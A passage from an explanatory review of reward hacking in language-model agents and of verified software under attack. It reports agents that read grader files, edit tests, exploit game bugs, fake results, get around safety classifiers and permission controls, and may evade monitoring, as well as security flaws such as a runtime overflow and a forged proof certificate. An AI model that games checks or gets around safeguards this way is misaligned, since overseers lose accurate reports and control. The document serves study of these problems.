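Clipping, which *Learn from the Gap* gives as the reason for dropping the KL penalty, limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can move in total. It removes the incentive to push a token's probability more than, say, 20% above its value before the update, but the next update starts from the new value. A one-token exploit whose probability grew by 20% per update could go from one in a million answers to half of them in 72 updates, provided the policy kept sampling it.

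A low learning rate and a short run also limit how far the policy moves from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL divergence from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the length of a run would roughly quadruple the divergence.

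## Language-model agents that see a shortcut and do not take it

A model no longer earns rewards once training ends, but it can still run into exploits in the tasks people give it. Agents built on language models can open files, run code and often read the script that will score them. Researchers have begun to leave exploits within reach of these agents and count how often the agents use them. This count does not distinguish an agent that notices an exploit and leaves it alone from one that never notices it or one that tries it and fails.

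*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) includes an excerpt from a run in which the agent clearly noticed an exploit. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was playing Wordle, a game of guessing a secret five-letter word. The researchers had planted a bug in the game's code, which the agent could read. If a guess was too short, the game filled in the missing letters from the secret word. Gemini worked this out, then wrote that the exploit was "off the table because it violates the game's rules". It had one guess left and nine possible words, four of them beginning with B. If all nine were equally likely, an honest guess would win one time in nine, while entering only the letter B would win four times in nine.

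Gemini's restraint was limited. In the same passage, it wrote that it was looking into where the game stored the secret word. In another excerpt, it found the same bug and planned to use it. The reason it gave for holding back may not have been the real one, or may have mattered only in that game, which makes it harder to predict what Gemini will do next. But the excerpts show that it understood the bug, could plan to use it, and at least once went back to ordinary guessing.

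### Not noticing, failing and declining

To check whether an agent has simply failed to notice an exploit, researchers can point it out and see what changes. Roth and colleagues did this with a file that contained the secret Wordle word. They ran Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 30 times at each of six levels of concealment. When the prompt gave the file's location, both models read it every time. When they had to find it themselves, neither ever did, even at the level where they only had to list the contents of the folder they were already in. Their zeros at those levels look like a failure to search, because both models read the file once they knew where it was. (Mentioning the file in the prompt may also have looked like permission to open it.)

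A benchmark that counts only successful exploits will classify an agent as honest even if it tried to cheat and failed. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave agents coding tasks in which the tests contradicted the instructions, and counted every pass as cheating. A failed attempt to cheat therefore scores zero, just as an honest refusal does. The failed attempt still leaves traces, such as an edited test or a hard-coded answer that doesn't pass.

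Showing that an agent declined an exploit takes the most evidence, because the agent must have identified the exploit, been able to use it, and then done something else. The clearest sign is that the agent reports the exploit to a person, if the set-up allows it.

### Cheating when honest work is possible

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks they could do honestly. The tasks fall into four families of six steps each: building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through server logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from fragments. The agents could run commands and Python code, and their instructions did not mention cheating or oversight. Thaman says the set-up contains no deliberately added exploits. It keeps grading scripts and some of the grader's files near the agent's own, as public benchmarks often do.

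In one task, the agent had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. Filtering the log honestly takes about eight tool calls. In one run, OpenAI's o3 listed the folder, found an index made for the grader, and copied the answers from it in two calls. When Thaman removed the index, o3 did the task honestly, so it had not needed the shortcut.

Thaman logged every command and file access, then used fixed rules to flag exploits such as reading the grader's files, changing the scoring code, or forging the output of a skipped step. A manual review confirmed exploits in 47 of 50 flagged runs. A review of 50 unflagged runs found none, but that sample is too small to rule out a low rate of them. If 5% of unflagged runs contained an exploit, a sample of 50 would still contain none about 8% of the time.

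The table shows how often each model used an exploit. The hard tasks have the same exploits but require more work to do honestly.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
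| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

For the two models with no recorded exploits, the 95% confidence interval extends up to 1.3%. Small differences between models mean little. For example, Thaman reports a rate of 0.4% for DeepSeek-V3 on data-pipeline tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a sample of ten instances of six steps each, where a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%.

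The zeros also don't show whether the Claude models saw a shortcut and declined it. Thaman's rules treat listing a folder as harmless, so a run counts as clean whether the agent saw the grader's files and left them alone or never looked. The published rates combine these two cases, which could probably be separated using the logs.

Thaman then made the environment harder to exploit by moving the grader out of the agent's reach, removing the extra files, checking intermediate steps and randomizing file names or contents. These changes cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The lower exploit rate is poor evidence of restraint, because the agents had less to exploit. But the steady success rate suggests that the agents had mostly been cheating on tasks they could complete without cheating.

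### Models with different training

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same pretrained model. V3's later training relied mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero's used reinforcement learning. R1-Zero exploited 13.9% of the tasks and V3 only 0.6%, with a similar gap in all four task families. Thaman calls this strong evidence of an association but not a clean test of reinforcement learning, since the two models' later training differed in other ways.

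Thaman also points to the same pattern at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, where the models more focused on reasoning cheated more. The Anthropic comparison is the weakest because it treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet as more focused on reasoning than the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the gap could equally mean that Anthropic got better at suppressing exploits. Thaman says the newer model was also trained with reinforcement learning, so this kind of training evidently does not always produce a model that takes every shortcut.

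Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. They used eight settings, five of which involve no coding:

- In a data-entry task, one of the files is empty, and the checking script looks only for an answer in the right format. The model games the task if it makes up an answer and doesn't mention the gap.
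- In a sales task, the model can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.
- In two coding tasks, one easy and one hard, passing every test means satisfying one that is wrong.
- In two multiple-choice tasks, the prompt reveals that a wrong or harmful choice will score well.
- A customer-service task checks whether the model offers its rating link less often to angry customers than to friendly ones.
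- An email task checks whether the model hides a message recommending a rival email assistant more often than a similar message about a different product.

In the last two settings, the researchers compare rates across many runs, so no single run proves anything. They also set negative differences to zero, so random variation alone can give an unbiased model a small positive score.

Reasoning training raised the average exploit rate in all four model pairs, by between 32% and 170% relative to the earlier model. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. But some of the earlier models had trouble making any progress on complicated tasks such as data entry, so they could not have cheated. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability rather than greater willingness to cheat.

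More time to reason had a weaker effect. All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort cheated more at high effort, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. Extra reasoning could help a model find an exploit or give it a chance to reconsider. The two Claude models, however, cheated at least as much with no reasoning as with high effort.

### Harder tasks and longer work

All 13 models in Thaman's benchmark cheated more on the hard tasks than on the standard ones, including the two whose cheating rate had been zero. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard tasks, compared with 12 on the standard ones. Thaman concludes that cheating becomes more attractive when honest work gets harder. But longer runs also give an agent more chances to come across an exploit.

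The Wordle experiments help distinguish between these explanations. Roth and colleagues made the game harder by cutting the number of guesses from six to two, which gave the agent fewer turns. Cheating still tended to increase with difficulty across their three games and five models, although they ran each combination only ten times. As with the maths problems that Lyu and colleagues used in training, exploits became more common where honest success was rare.

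Even a low exploit rate per task can add up over a long job. If a model exploits 1.8% of tasks and tasks are independent, it has about an 84% chance of using at least one exploit in 100 tasks. For the models with no recorded exploits, the upper end of the confidence interval would still give a 73% chance.

Thaman tested this more directly by joining two to seven steps into a chain. Exploits were rare in short chains, then rose sharply at length five and levelled off. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see, so the agent can no longer confirm that its work is right. This suggests that the kind of work matters as well as the amount. But with only five chains of each length per model, the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

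Exploits may also cluster. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row while remembering the earlier games. The models often took several games to find the file with the answer, but after using it once they nearly always used it again. Their good behaviour in the first few games was therefore often due to not having found the file. When exploits cluster like this, fewer long jobs will contain one than the calculation above suggests, but the affected jobs will contain many.

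### Instructions and a way to report the problem

Zhong and colleagues show that wording can strongly affect the result. In one of their impossible tasks, a test required an output of 3 when the correct output was 2. Some agents edited such tests to pass them. Others wrote code that detected the test input, counted how often the test had called it, or made every comparison return equal.

On short programming problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt told it only to implement the function and leave the tests alone. A stricter prompt, which told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test and not to tailor code to the tests, reduced cheating to 1%. For o3, the rate fell from above 85% to 33%. Scores on the original problems did not differ significantly between the two prompts, so the stricter wording had not simply made the models worse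 at coding.

The strict wording worked less well on larger tasks based on real software projects, where GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time. When the researchers let agents end a run by flagging the task for a person, GPT-5's rate fell to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Ending a run early leaves fewer attempts at cheating, but that can't explain most of GPT-5's drop, because allowing multiple attempts had raised the average cheating rate only from 33% to 38%. GPT-5 evidently could recognize many of these impossible tasks, and much of its cheating depended on having no accepted way to flag them.

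Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a similar effect in data entry. When they told models to skip any task they could not solve, exploit rates fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. This worked less well in the coding settings. Telling models not to use the specific exploit also helped, and nearly eliminated invalid sales. Developers can't name an exploit they don't know about, so a general ban is more realistic. Roth and colleagues found that one reduced cheating in all five models they tested but did not eliminate it.

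Anthropic has tested its own models with and without such instructions. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the company's results, gives these rates for tasks with no honest solution:

| Task | Model | No anti-hacking instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer through its screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
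| Using a computer through its screen | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model, Mythos Preview, cheated less in every case and responded better to the instruction. Opus 4.6 cheated more on computer-use tasks after the instruction, which may be noise. These rates are much higher than the zero rates Thaman reported for earlier Claude models, but those models had tasks that could be finished honestly.

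An agent that rarely uses one kind of exploit may still use another often. Roth and colleagues tested 12 models on 21 games and planted four kinds of exploit: a file with the answer, a bug in the game's code, a file that revealed the opponent's instructions, and a file that let the agent send the opponent false instructions. The software automatically flagged any use of these exploits. GPT-5.4 never opened an answer file but used a bug in 28% of its runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro used a bug in only 8% but read its opponent's instructions in 34%. Some of these reads may have been out of curiosity, since the prompts did not say that the files were off limits.

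### Gaming without seeing a shortcut

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, report results from text-based games that seem to show the opposite. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B on AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles from 2017. Five of the puzzles have a visible score and a hidden one that measures what the designers wanted. Without any training on the puzzles, the models often did well on the visible score but badly on the hidden one. In the tomato-watering puzzle, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the visible score and 3.4 on the hidden one. In smaller models, further reinforcement learning on the visible score widened the gap.

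These results are good evidence that capable models can game a score without special training, but weaker evidence that they knowingly take shortcuts. The prompts showed the grid, the agent's symbol and the possible moves, but not the goal. In one puzzle, all four models took a forbidden route whether or not a supervisor was present. An agent that understood the supervisor's role and wanted to exploit its absence would probably have behaved differently when the supervisor was present.

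In a boat-racing puzzle, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth between two squares to collect the same points, while the Thinking version of Qwen3 completed laps of the track. Qwen3 earned 24.1 on the visible score and GPT-5-mini only 9.4. Stepping back and forth was therefore a poor way to exploit the visible score, and Qwen3 lost no points by avoiding it.

To check whether the missing goal explained the failures, Çağatan and Zhao told the non-Thinking version of Qwen3 to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still far below the 48.4 that the Thinking version reached without being told the goal. The missing goal therefore explained only part of the problem.

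One of the safe results was also accidental. In a puzzle about accepting interruption, the Thinking version of Qwen3 scored 41.3 on the hidden measure, close to the maximum. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an object to collect. When it moved onto the square and the environment shut it down, it concluded that it must have picked the object up.

NIST, the US standards agency, defines cheating in evaluations by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model understood that intent. This definition suits benchmarks that measure ability, because an accidental exploit makes the score as misleading as a deliberate one does. But it can't show whether a model would decline an exploit it recognized.

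### When the agent may know it is a test

A model that declines an exploit may have recognized that it was in a test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models very rarely mentioned this possibility in their eight settings, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down. They also cite work by Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the two models with no recorded exploits on Thaman's standard tasks. When researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it less likely to express awareness of a test, it behaved worse in some scenarios designed to tempt it. The lack of recorded exploits on Thaman's tasks could therefore partly reflect the model being cautious because it suspected a test.

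However, models that recognize a test do not always behave well. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. METR saw the model reason about the evaluation environment and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work with code designed to reveal the hidden tests. OpenAI also acknowledges cases of cheating and fabricated research results in its system card, as quoted by R&D World.

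METR could not get a reliable measure of Sol's ability because of the cheating. It was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR counted the runs with cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
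| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Excluding the runs with cheating left no data for several long tasks, which implies that Sol cheated in every attempt at them. An average over all tasks would hide this. METR notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can also affect how often models cheat.

Monitoring ordinary use is less artificial than testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission controls, or started other agents with permission checks turned off. Monitoring of the company's internal use found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of completions. But most completions probably offered no such opportunity, so the model probably takes a shortcut more often than this when it finds one. The figure also excludes any cases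 the monitor missed. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is unusually good at controlling what appears in its visible reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

METR found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. METR says it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, since those models might have learned to avoid detection.

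## Formally verified software under red teams and fuzzing

Developers who can't rely on an agent's restraint can try to build software with no flaws to exploit. The most rigorous way to do this is formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program meets a written specification. Several verified programs have faced red teams, people assigned to break a safeguard to test its strength, or fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. Nearly all the flaws found were outside the parts the proofs cover.

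### What a proof covers

Imagine a simple compressor that replaces each run of a letter with a count and the letter, so that "aaab" becomes "3a1b". Its specification could be that decompressing a compressed text always returns the original. Testing can check this only for the texts somebody tries, but a proof can cover every text:

1. The empty text compresses to nothing, which decompresses to the empty text.
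2. Suppose some text comes back correctly. Adding a letter to its end either raises the last count by one or starts a new pair with a count of 1. In both cases, decompressing returns the old text followed by the new letter.
3. Adding letters one at a time can produce any text, so every text comes back correctly.

In a machine-checked proof, a program called a proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

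*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes a real theorem of this kind about lean-zip, a compression program written in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The theorem is that, for any input smaller than one gigabyte, decompressing the compressed version returns the input. The number of possible inputs has about 2.6 billion digits, so testing could cover only a tiny fraction of them.

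A specification can be weaker than it looks. A "compressor" that leaves every text unchanged would satisfy this specification. The theorem also doesn't cover files that the compressor did not write, which are the kind an attacker would send.

The proof also assumes that everything used to check it and run lean-zip is correct. This trusted computing base consists of the proof checker, the compiler, the operating system, the processor, and Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory while a program runs.

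### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel has full control of the machine and decides what every other program may touch. seL4 is a microkernel, which means it keeps only the functions that need this control, in about 10,000 lines of code. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes what its proofs cover:

- **Functional correctness:** everything the code does matches an abstract specification of the kernel. This rules out common errors such as writing past the end of a block of memory.
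- **Authority confinement:** no component of the system ever gains more access than the access policy allows.
- **Integrity:** no component can change data unless the policy lets it.
- **Confidentiality:** no component can learn about another without permission, provided that designers configure the system strictly enough.

On one family of processors, ARMv7, the proofs extend to the machine code, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

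The seL4 proofs assume that the hardware behaves as expected. They also leave out timing channels, through which one program learns another's secrets from how long operations take. The proof covered only a precise model of the code that sets up the system's components after the kernel starts, not the code itself. seL4 runs on several kinds of processor, but the full set of proofs was current only on ARMv7 when the article appeared.

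*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) puts the work at two person-years to design and write the kernel and 11 more to prove it correct, with a proof of about 480,000 lines. Changes also take a lot of work. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, cites a new feature that took about a person-year to re-verify. Designers therefore tend to verify a small kernel and use it to contain larger programs that would be too much work to verify.

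### DARPA's drone and helicopter

The US defence research agency DARPA tested this approach in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). The test vehicles included a small quadcopter with openly available software and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that flies itself but has room for two pilots.

The red team consisted of professional security testers with full access to the documentation and source code. They could not touch the vehicles, and attacks on the hardware were out of scope. They first spent six weeks testing the original versions. According to Fisher and colleagues, they connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

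DARPA's case study, *HACMS*, says that Boeing's engineers had been confident that the Little Bird helicopter was immune to such attacks. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, reports that the red team broke in within an hour through configuration and memory errors in third-party components. The team could then have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

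The researchers rebuilt the software in three 18-month phases. In the first, they rewrote most of the quadcopter's code, partly in Ivory, a language that prevents many memory errors. They proved that the quadcopter would drop any malformed or unauthenticated message and would eventually act on any valid message that reached it.

In the second phase, the developers deliberately added an unverified program, a camera application running on Linux. seL4 kept it in a separate partition from the code that talked to the ground station. The Linux partition could send messages to a component that handled encryption, but it could not access that component's memory or the connection that carried flight commands. The red team then received root access (full administrator control) to the Linux partition, as if it had already broken in.

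| Test | What the attackers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both original vehicles | Source code and documents | Took control of both |
| Quadcopter after phase 1 | Source code and documents, for six weeks | Found no way in |
| Both vehicles after phase 2 | The same, plus root access to the Linux partition | Found no way in from outside and no way out of the partition |
| Quadcopter in flight | Root access to the Linux partition | Destroyed the camera application, with no effect on flight |
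| Little Bird in flight, February 2017 | Rogue camera software and an infected USB stick | Compromised some subsystems, with no effect on safe flight |

Little Bird flew its route autonomously with people on board during the last test. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* mentions one safety pilot, who never touched the controls, while DARPA mentions two test pilots.

The failed attacks are more informative because the same team, with the same kind of access, had broken into the original Little Bird in an hour but could not break into the new one in six weeks. The attackers also knew the design unusually well because they took part in design meetings, as Fisher recounts in *DARPA’s HACMS Program*. But they reported what they found after each round so that the designers could fix it, an advantage the defenders would not have against a real enemy.

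How much of the improvement came from the proofs is harder to determine. The original quadcopter had an unencrypted radio link, and adding authentication would have stopped some attacks without any formal verification. The quadcopter also withstood its first six weeks of red-team testing before it ran seL4. A fair test of the kernel proofs would need a second vehicle with the same partitions on an unverified kernel, which HACMS did not have.

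Much of the software on the final vehicles had no proof of correctness. The Ivory language prevents memory errors but does not ensure that a program behaves correctly. The networking component was ordinary C code, and Little Bird's flight computer ran a commercial operating system without comparable proofs. The designers accepted this because the verified kernel on the other computer separated the flight computer from the outside world. But they argued only informally that the kernel's proved properties made the whole aircraft secure.

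### What the attackers could still do

Isolating the quadcopter's camera from the flight controls did not protect the camera itself. McKenna (2017), in *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, quotes the project's Darren Cofer as saying that hackers might still use the unprotected Wi-Fi to interrupt the camera.

The Little Bird helicopter can use its camera to lock onto a position and circle it, so losing the camera can end a mission. In the original version, a virus on a USB stick spread from the flight-data logger to the camera software and commanded the camera to fold away. In the new version, the virus could not get past the logger. But an attacker who started inside the camera's partition could presumably still disable the camera and force the crew to abandon the mission. They could also send false data to the mission software, which checks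 what it receives but might not catch everything.

The designers excluded other attacks from the start. Cofer and colleagues note that anyone can jam a radio link or flood it with messages, so no proof can guarantee that commands will arrive. They also assumed that an authorized operator may do anything with the aircraft, including crash it. An attacker who steals an operator's identity can therefore do the same, even with the verified software running correctly.

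Working within the agreed limits, the red team reported no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the verified components. Its final report described the vehicles as "resilient against most forms of attack", a more modest claim than some of the publicity made.

DARPA brought the quadcopter to DEF CON, a large hacker conference, on 6 August 2021 and invited people to attack it. Gernot Heiser (2021), one of the researchers behind seL4, announced on the project's mailing list that the attackers had completely failed to defeat the kernel. His report adds little to the evidence from the six-week tests, because he doesn't say how many people tried, what they attempted or how long they had.

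DARPA also says that nobody has hacked the system to this day. This is stronger evidence for the quadcopter, whose code is public, than for Little Bird, which few outsiders have had the chance to attack.

### Random tests of C compilers

Yang, Chen and colleagues ran a more closely matched comparison on compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor. A compiler error can introduce a flaw into a program whose source code is perfect. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built a tool called Csmith to look for such errors:

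1. Csmith writes a random program in C that has only one correct result.
2. Several compilers translate the program.
3. The researchers run every version and compare the results.
4. If one version disagrees with the majority, its compiler probably has a bug.

Over three years, Csmith's developers reported 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used. One version of GCC translated a comparison so that 1 came out greater than 255. Csmith made every compiler they tested crash and silently mistranslate valid programs. Finding both kinds of error in the commercial compilers took only a few hours.

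CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the instructions it produces do what the source code says. Researchers tested it for the equivalent of about six years on one processor and found no errors in its middle section, which rewrites code to make it faster. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in that section.

The researchers did find errors elsewhere in CompCert. Six were in the front end, which reads the source code and had no proof at the time. In one case, CompCert produced code that treated −1 as greater than a value that could only be 0 or 1. Two more were in CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. The proof was valid for the processor as described, but CompCert could generate instructions with numbers too large for a real PowerPC to run. The assembler, the next program in the chain,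 rejected those instructions.

CompCert's developer responded partly by extending the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no mistranslations.

The Csmith result is stronger evidence for verification than the HACMS tests in one respect, because the same search found many bugs in unverified compilers. Csmith was also designed to concentrate on the middle section of compilers. However, it did not generate programs with floating-point numbers, text strings or recursion, so the six CPU-years of testing did not cover those parts of the language.

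### Two tests from 2026

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* tested lean-zip with Anthropic's Claude. Ten AI agents had written the program and its proofs. The author first removed the theorems and documentation because Claude might give up if it learned that the code "had no bugs". Claude then set up 16 fuzzers, which ran for about 19 hours, and wrote 48 attack files based on known flaws in similar programs.

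The fuzzers completed 105,823,818 runs without finding a memory error in the verified code. But they did find two problems elsewhere.

One bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files and had no theorems proved about it. A header gives the size of the compressed data that follows, and the parser tried to reserve that much memory without checking it against the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a header that gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard unzip program checks the header's size first.

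The other problem was in Lean's own runtime. To allocate an array of n bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for bookkeeping. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and the program can write far past the end of them. Attackers can often use such an error to take over a program. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, and a malicious ZIP file could trigger it through lean-zip.

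The result for the verified code is encouraging but narrower than the number of runs suggests, because the testing tools mainly detected crashes and memory errors. They would probably have missed it if lean-zip had decompressed a file incorrectly. Lean also prevents many memory errors in any program, even one with no theorems proved about it, so the test is stronger evidence for the safety of the language than for the round-trip theorem.

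The second test concerns Linux, which lets users run small programs inside its kernel through a system called eBPF. Linux checks each program first and rejects any it can't show to be safe. This sometimes blocks safe programs, so a research project called BCF lets users submit a proof of safety, known as a certificate, which a checker inside the kernel then checks. If the checker accepts an invalid certificate, an unsafe program can run with the kernel's full powers.

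Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (*Keel*, 2026) found 13 bugs in BCF's unverified checker while building a verified replacement. One was in a rule that treated y × a < x × a as equivalent to y < x whenever a is positive. This fails when multiplication overflows. 8-bit signed numbers run from −128 to 127, so 64 × 2 wraps around to −128, and 64 × 2 < 0 × 2 is true even though 64 < 0 is false. The rule could therefore prove a false statement, from which anything follows. The researchers used this to write a 13-step certificate that BCF's checker accepted as proof of any safety condition.

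They noticed the mistake when they could not prove the rule correct. Other, simpler bugs made the checker accept whatever conclusion the certificate gave for some kinds of step, without checking it.

Cai and colleagues proved that Keel, their replacement for BCF's checker, accepts a certificate only if the safety condition holds, and that it always finishes without memory errors or leaks. They then ran both checkers on 64 million altered versions of existing certificates. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory. It also rejected the forged certificates that BCF's checker had accepted.

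The researchers found and confirmed the 13 bugs in several ways, including failed proofs and reading the code, so the count doesn't measure how often BCF's checker failed on the same 64 million inputs. The result also needs independent confirmation because the researchers designed the tests of their own program.

Keel achieved this without rejecting more programs. Of 1,588 real eBPF files, kernels loaded the same 1,226 with either checker. Keel's guarantee still depends on the older part of Linux that determines which safety condition must be proved. If that part specifies the wrong condition, Keel can correctly accept a proof that does not establish that the program is safe.

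### Flaws at the edges of proofs

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three verified systems that run on several computers: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, including some that crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

MIT's lecture notes on this work, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, trace such bugs to places where verified code depends on something unverified. Developers may make a wrong assumption about the operating system, for example, or misuse the verification tool. The specification can also omit a necessary requirement. If it does not require the system to carry out each request at most once, the system could charge a customer twice even with a valid proof.

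These bugs need different remedies. lean-zip's archive parser needed a stated requirement and a proof that the parser meets it, while CompCert needed a more accurate description of the processor. The error in Lean's runtime required fixing code that every Lean program relies on, and no additional theorem about compression would have revealed it.

An attacker who knows what a proof doesn't cover can concentrate on that. This resembles the move to the nearest unblocked strategy in Arbital's article on patching, except that a proof rules out a whole class of behaviour at once, and defenders can use its assumptions to decide where to look next. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* recommends directing testing and code review this way. Developers can then verify some of the remaining parts, as CompCert's developers did, although they will always have to trust some hardware.

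### When there is no flaw to find

Donaldson, who spent years on verification before moving to fuzzing, points out that finding bugs depends as much on how reliable the target already is as on how good the search is. A proof gives evidence, independent of any search, that the target has no flaw of a particular kind. Searching is still useful for checking the proof's assumptions.

Verified software is therefore a different sort of counterexample from the Q\*bert bug or the junk answers that Lyu and colleagues studied, which were there to be found. If seL4's proofs and their assumptions hold, no amount of optimization will let a program in one partition change data that the policy protects. Such cases count against the assumption that there is always an exploit to find, though they are consistent with the claim that a strong enough search eventually finds any exploit that exists.

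These results about verified software also don't conflict with the theorem by Skalse and colleagues. The theorem concerns rewards that rank policies, whereas seL4's integrity requirement ranks nothing and specifies exactly which changes to data are forbidden. Nobody knows how to specify a helpful answer that exactly, so verification is much better suited to the sandbox that confines a model than to the reward used to train it.

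Attackers have also become stronger since DARPA's tests. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos Preview can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that one bug it found was 27 years old. The HACMS red team and Csmith both predate such models. A long search of seL4 by such a model would be a harder test. If it found any exploits, they would most likely be in areas the proofs don't cover, such as timing channels, hardware and configuration mistakes.

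## Unproved safeguards that survived long searches

Most software has no proof like seL4's. People trust such software partly because testers and attackers have tried to break it for years and mostly failed. In 2026, searches with language models found ways to break some of these programs but not others, and a program's age did little to predict which.

### One scan of curl

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with more than 20 billion installations. It has about 176,000 lines of C, a language that does little to prevent memory errors. Its maintainers have fuzzed it for years, and outside experts have audited it several times. According to Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, AI tools from Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI then prompted another 200 to 300 fixes in eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of these closed vulnerabilities, meaning bugs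 that an attacker could use.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding vulnerabilities that only selected organizations would get it at first. Stenberg accepted an offer of access but never received it, so someone else scanned curl with the model and sent him the report on 6 May. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 lesser bugs, but no memory-safety vulnerabilities.

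Stenberg had expected a long list. He concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", since he saw no sign that it found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools. He acknowledged that those tools had the advantage of running first, when there were more easy bugs to find. He also thought AI tools were much better at finding bugs than traditional code analyzers.

Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that by late May, Mythos had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, about 82 per project. The projects differ in size, and Anthropic may have searched some harder than others, but curl's five is so far below the average that earlier searchers had probably removed most of what a quick scan could find.

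A reader of Stenberg's post objected that one scan is a weak search, and that if the model had run only once, better or repeated prompting might have found more. Stenberg didn't know how much computing the scan had used. It was only one scan, but it involved more than a single prompt. The full report, which he published in July, describes several copies of a model reading files in parallel and a second check of every finding.

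### What later searches of curl found

The next six months largely supported the objection. curl's June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, which Stenberg called a project record. The next release fixed nine, and the one on 14 October fixed 22, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). The drop to nine is poor evidence that curl was running out of flaws, because the maintainers had stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July.

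Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and related posts that curl's maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November. That is about a third of all the vulnerabilities found in curl since the project began.

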